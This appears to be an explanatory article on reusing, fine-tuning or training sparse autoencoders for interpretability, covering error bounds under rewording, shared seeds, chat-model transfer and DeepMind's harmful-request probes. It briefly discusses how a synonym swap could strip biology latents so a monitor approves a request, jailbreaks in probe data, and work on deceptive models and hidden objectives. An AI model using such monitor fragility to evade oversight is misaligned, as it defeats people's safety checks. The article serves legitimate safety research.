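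Researchers can only partly study the effects of chat tuning with a dictionary they did not train. An SAE trained on the base model can show which of its latents fire more often in the chat model, but it has no latents for features that only the chat model has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models together, but someone has to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models.

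### Following latents through the layers

Chanin and colleagues relied mostly on Gemma Scope's SAEs for their spelling test of absorption. Sun and colleagues used the same suite to see how dense latents change from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B, and took the latents' firing frequencies from Neuronpedia. To find latents that track position, they ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then correlated the projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage.

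Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common only before layer 10, while latents that track position within the whole passage appeared throughout the model. Adding extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. The number of dense latents rose sharply just before the model's output. None of these trends would be visible in a single SAE, and training one for each of the 26 layers would have taken far more compute than the analysis.

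The researchers could not use Gemma Scope to answer their other main question, whether dense latents come from SAE training or from the model. To test this, they had to train their own TopK SAEs on 1 billion tokens, at two widths. These SAEs differ in design from Gemma Scope's, so a result about one might not apply to the other, though they found dense latents in nearly opposite pairs in both.

### Guaranteed bounds on an SAE's error

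Ladner and Althoff used downloaded SAEs to study how badly an SAE can fail when someone rewords a sentence. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a sentence from Wikipedia and pick the content word with the most dictionary senses.
2. Reword the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Record the residual stream at the chosen word for every version.
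4. Build a box that contains all these vectors, by letting each coordinate vary between its lowest and highest recorded value.
5. Find a number δ such that, for every vector in the box, no coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction is off by more than δ.

Testing vectors one at a time can show that the error gets at least as large as some value, but it can't rule out a worse case. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculate with ranges. If every coordinate of an activation can vary by up to ε, a latent with encoder row w has a raw value that can vary by up to

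ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The SAE from the earlier example has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) and the offsets −0.2, −0.1 and 0. At x = (3, 1), the third latent has a raw value of −1. With ε = 0.5, that value can change by up to 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7, so it stays between −1.7 and −0.3 and the latent never fires. The other two latents always fire, and the reconstruction is off by 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, so δ = 0.2 for the whole box. With ε = 1, the third latent's raw value can reach 0.4. The latent then subtracts up to 0.24 from the first coordinate of the reconstruction, which raises δ to 0.44.

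In a real SAE, thousands of latents may or may not fire somewhere in the box, and the bound must cover the worst combination. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the researchers proved a δ below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the residual stream. In a test at layer 6 with the same ε for every sentence, the median bound rose from 11 at ε = 0.01 to 320 at ε = 0.1 and 51,200 at ε = 0.5, where it is correct but too loose to be useful. For 131,037 of the 131,072 latents in one SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, the method could not determine whether they would fire under the heaviest rewording.

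The largest errors the researchers actually found also grew in later layers, so loose bounds don't explain everything. Their main results are for GPT-2, and an appendix covers Gemma Scope and other SAEs. Each proof took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so a small group can do this research with SAEs that others trained.

They also searched each box for the vector that most changed the list of the 20 strongest latents. When the box covered only one-synonym changes, roughly 17 or 18 of the 20 latents stayed on the list for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, but only about 11 for GPT-2.

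These results are less alarming than the paper suggests. In its opening example, the strongest latents for a request about how to "culture a sample" include several about biology. After one word is replaced with a synonym, these disappear from the list, and someone who relied on it might approve the request. According to the appendix, the new wording, "somebody" instead of "someone", only defined a box with the two sentences' activation vectors at opposite corners. A search algorithm then looked inside the box for a vector without the biology latents. If the two vectors differ in all 2,304 coordinates, the box has 2²³⁰⁴ corners, and only two of them come from the sentences. The other corners may be vectors that no text would produce.

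Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned a GPT-2 SAE to keep its error small throughout the boxes. (They attribute the SAE to OpenAI, but its ReLU and 24,576 latents match Bloom's release.) The proven bounds fell by about 90%, and the average number of active latents fell from 74 to 14. Still, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This is probably partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

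### Latents with the same starting point

Researchers can use a suite that covers every layer to try to trace a feature through a model. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they listed whether latents persist from one layer to the next as an open problem. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched the latents of adjacent Gemma 2 layers with some success. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, and concluded that the successful matches probably depended on this.

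Gemma Scope's SAEs begin training with random decoder directions, and the encoder starts as a copy of them. If the SAEs for layers 12 and 13 had the same width and started from the same random numbers, latent 500 in each began with the same direction. Because the residual stream carries much the same information at both layers, training may have moved the two latents in the same way. They would then match closely, even though a different seed might have produced a different latent at one of the layers.

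Researchers can check whether the shared starting weights influenced the two SAEs, and they don't need to train anything to do it. Matching uses only the directions of the latents and ignores their index numbers. If the starting weights had no influence, researchers should expect only about one matched pair in the whole dictionary to have the same index number in both SAEs, whatever the width. Hundreds of such pairs would be clear evidence that the shared start matters.

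Some latents should persist across layers even without a shared seed, because much of the residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next. To find out how many, researchers would have to retrain the SAE at one of the layers with a new seed and match the latents again. A shared seed also affects comparisons between SAEs at one layer that differ only in sparsity. If a latent appears at all five sparsity levels in Gemma Scope, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

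Reusing SAEs also makes studies less independent. Suppose a latent appears in only 5% of SAEs trained with different random seeds. A second group that trains its own SAE has a 5% chance of finding the latent, while one that downloads the first group's SAE is certain to find it. The group that downloads the SAE can confirm that the first group measured correctly, but it provides no new evidence that the latent reflects something in the language model.

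Much of the research on SAEs also uses the same few language models, especially GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and findings from one model may not hold for another. In Ladner and Althoff's results, the strongest latents appeared far more fragile in GPT-2 than in Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs for the two models also differ in width and design, so we can't tell whether the language models are responsible for the difference.

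### Chat models and unfamiliar text

An SAE is unlikely to learn features that rarely occur in its training text, and the usual scores may not show that they are missing. Suppose a study is about a feature that accounts for 0.5% of the variance in conversations but never occurs in the training text. Missing it completely would lower the SAE's explained variance on conversations by about half a percentage point, which few people would notice.

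In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of base models and inserted them into the chat versions, and also did the reverse. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model had about the same loss with the base model's SAE as with one trained on the chat model itself.

Transfer failed in two cases. The SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's unusually long vectors, such as those at the start-of-text marker. These made up less than 1% of the vectors, but the errors spread, so the researchers had to exclude them from much of the analysis. The SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B also transferred badly as a whole, though some individual latents may have carried over. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model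 and on how its developers fine-tuned it.

Training on chat data can help even where a base SAE transfers. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from SAEs trained on real conversations, which had not been used to train Gemma Scope's original chat SAEs. The team trained some SAEs from scratch and fine-tuned existing ones. Both kinds were better than the originals for detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues say this agrees with work by Kissane and colleagues, who have therefore provided evidence both that base SAEs can transfer and that training on chat data can help.

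Fine-tuning worked about as well as training from scratch. Resetting some latents first, to free them to learn chat features, did not significantly change how well the SAEs recognised harmful requests. Smith and colleagues recommend starting with an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. They acknowledge that their tests may have been too noisy to reveal smaller differences between the methods.

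An SAE trained on a smaller language model can also be a starting point for training one on a larger model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a linear map with an offset between the two models' residual streams and used it to convert the smaller model's SAE weights for the larger one. Starting from the converted SAE can reduce the compute needed for training by 50%.

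Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left the tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of Gemma Scope's training data, so its latents are unreliable at those positions.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. By 2025 it wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. It chose recognising harmful requests that differ from those in the training data, where it expected SAEs to have an advantage.

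Smith and colleagues worked with layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included both harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Another 3,850 examples, used for testing, came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks.

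Researchers compared linear probes with sparse probes that read only a few SAE latents. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

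The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single latent could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstructions had lost information that the probes needed, and testing only on familiar requests would not have shown this.

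SAEs did help the team find misleading patterns in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of request responded to question marks. Every question in the data was harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed several such patterns before the comparison. This helped the linear probes too, so the results slightly understate the SAEs' usefulness.

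Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested probes in conditions where they thought SAEs would help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to the methods the researchers could choose from did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until compared with a stronger method. They also found accidental patterns without an SAE, by looking at the text that most strongly activated a linear probe.

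Smith and colleagues also list other evidence. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when the probe could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and Engels found that probes built like attention heads, which can also draw on the whole text, generally matched this kind of advantage.

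Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The harmful-request results were one reason. Attempts to use SAEs for unlearning and steering had also disappointed, problems such as absorption had accumulated, and the few successes seemed to involve narrow or artificial tasks. The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but thought the field had put too much effort into them.

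### Objections and later evidence

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the dictionary_learning library, thought the sparse probes tested the wrong thing. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable latents, he would not expect a probe on a few of them to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. The test depends on a separate assumption, that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues also consider that this assumption may be wrong, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.

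But this objection doesn't apply to the probes trained on reconstructions, because those probes could use every latent. A perfect SAE would have lost no information, so the drop of 0.048 comes from a fault in these SAEs.

A commenter on the post argued that the comparison favoured linear probes, because a probe finds the best direction for a concept that people have already defined. An SAE might learn the model's own representation of harm, which could differ slightly from the human definition. A better test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues' test could not show this, because they labelled requests by the user's intent, whether or not the model refused. But someone who wants to block harmful requests needs the human definition, so the linear probe is the better choice for that purpose.

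Other replies defended SAEs as a way to discover unknown concepts. One researcher wrote that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, is the only way to learn something new. To train a linear probe, someone must know what to look for and collect examples of it, while an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had thought of. The DeepMind researchers largely agreed that discovery was the most promising use, but said many people had hoped for much more, including a complete and precise list of the model's concepts.

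Researchers also need to compare SAEs with other methods of discovery. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers had to find a language model's hidden objective. SAEs had seemed useful, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative. One of the DeepMind authors compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing how a model works. The same author was unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that require fewer resources.

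Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in correcting a known problem that no available data can isolate. For example, if profession and gender always go together in a set of biographies, someone who can identify the gender latents can delete them without collecting balanced data. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well in this case, so the example doesn't establish that SAEs are needed. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, because the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting better data.

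Later work gives some support to the view that SAEs can lead to discoveries. Sun and colleagues started with latents that fire often, without choosing a concept in advance, and found some that track position within a sentence or paragraph. They believe nobody had described these before. They did not check whether a simpler method would have found the same directions, so their work does not show that SAEs are the best way to make such discoveries.

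Google DeepMind also continued to release SAEs. Smith and colleagues had called for less work on improving reconstruction scores and more on fixing known flaws, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. Nine months later, the company released Gemma Scope 2, which used Matryoshka training. The company evidently still thinks SAEs are worth providing, although the release doesn't refute the negative results on practical tasks.

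### Whether to reuse, fine-tune or train

1. Write down the claim that the study should support. If it concerns seeds, training text or SAE designs, train new SAEs.
2. Try the simplest method that doesn't use an SAE, such as a linear probe for a known concept or a text search for an unknown one. If it works well enough, there may be no need for an SAE.
3. Look for a released SAE for the exact model, layer and site. If there is none, train one, starting from a smaller model's SAE if possible.
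4. Run the SAE on the text that the study will use. Compare its explained variance, its L0 and the model's loss with the published figures. If they are much worse, fine-tune it on similar text. This need not take long, as Yin and colleagues showed with their new activation function, though adapting an SAE to a new kind of text may take longer.
5. For a chat model, use an SAE trained on that model's own replies, or fine-tune a base SAE on them.
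6. If labels are available, train one linear probe on the activations and another on the reconstructions, and test both on unfamiliar text. If the second does clearly worse, the SAE is losing something that the study needs. Fine-tune it or train a new one, and repeat the test.
7. Read the latents that fire on the study's own text, giving more weight to those that fire often, as Smith and colleagues recommend. If 1% of the latents make no sense but account for 30% of all firings, a random sample of latents will look far better than the SAE really is.
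8. Before treating a latent as a feature of the language model, look for it in an SAE with a different seed. If no one has released one, train one SAE at the same layer and with the same settings.
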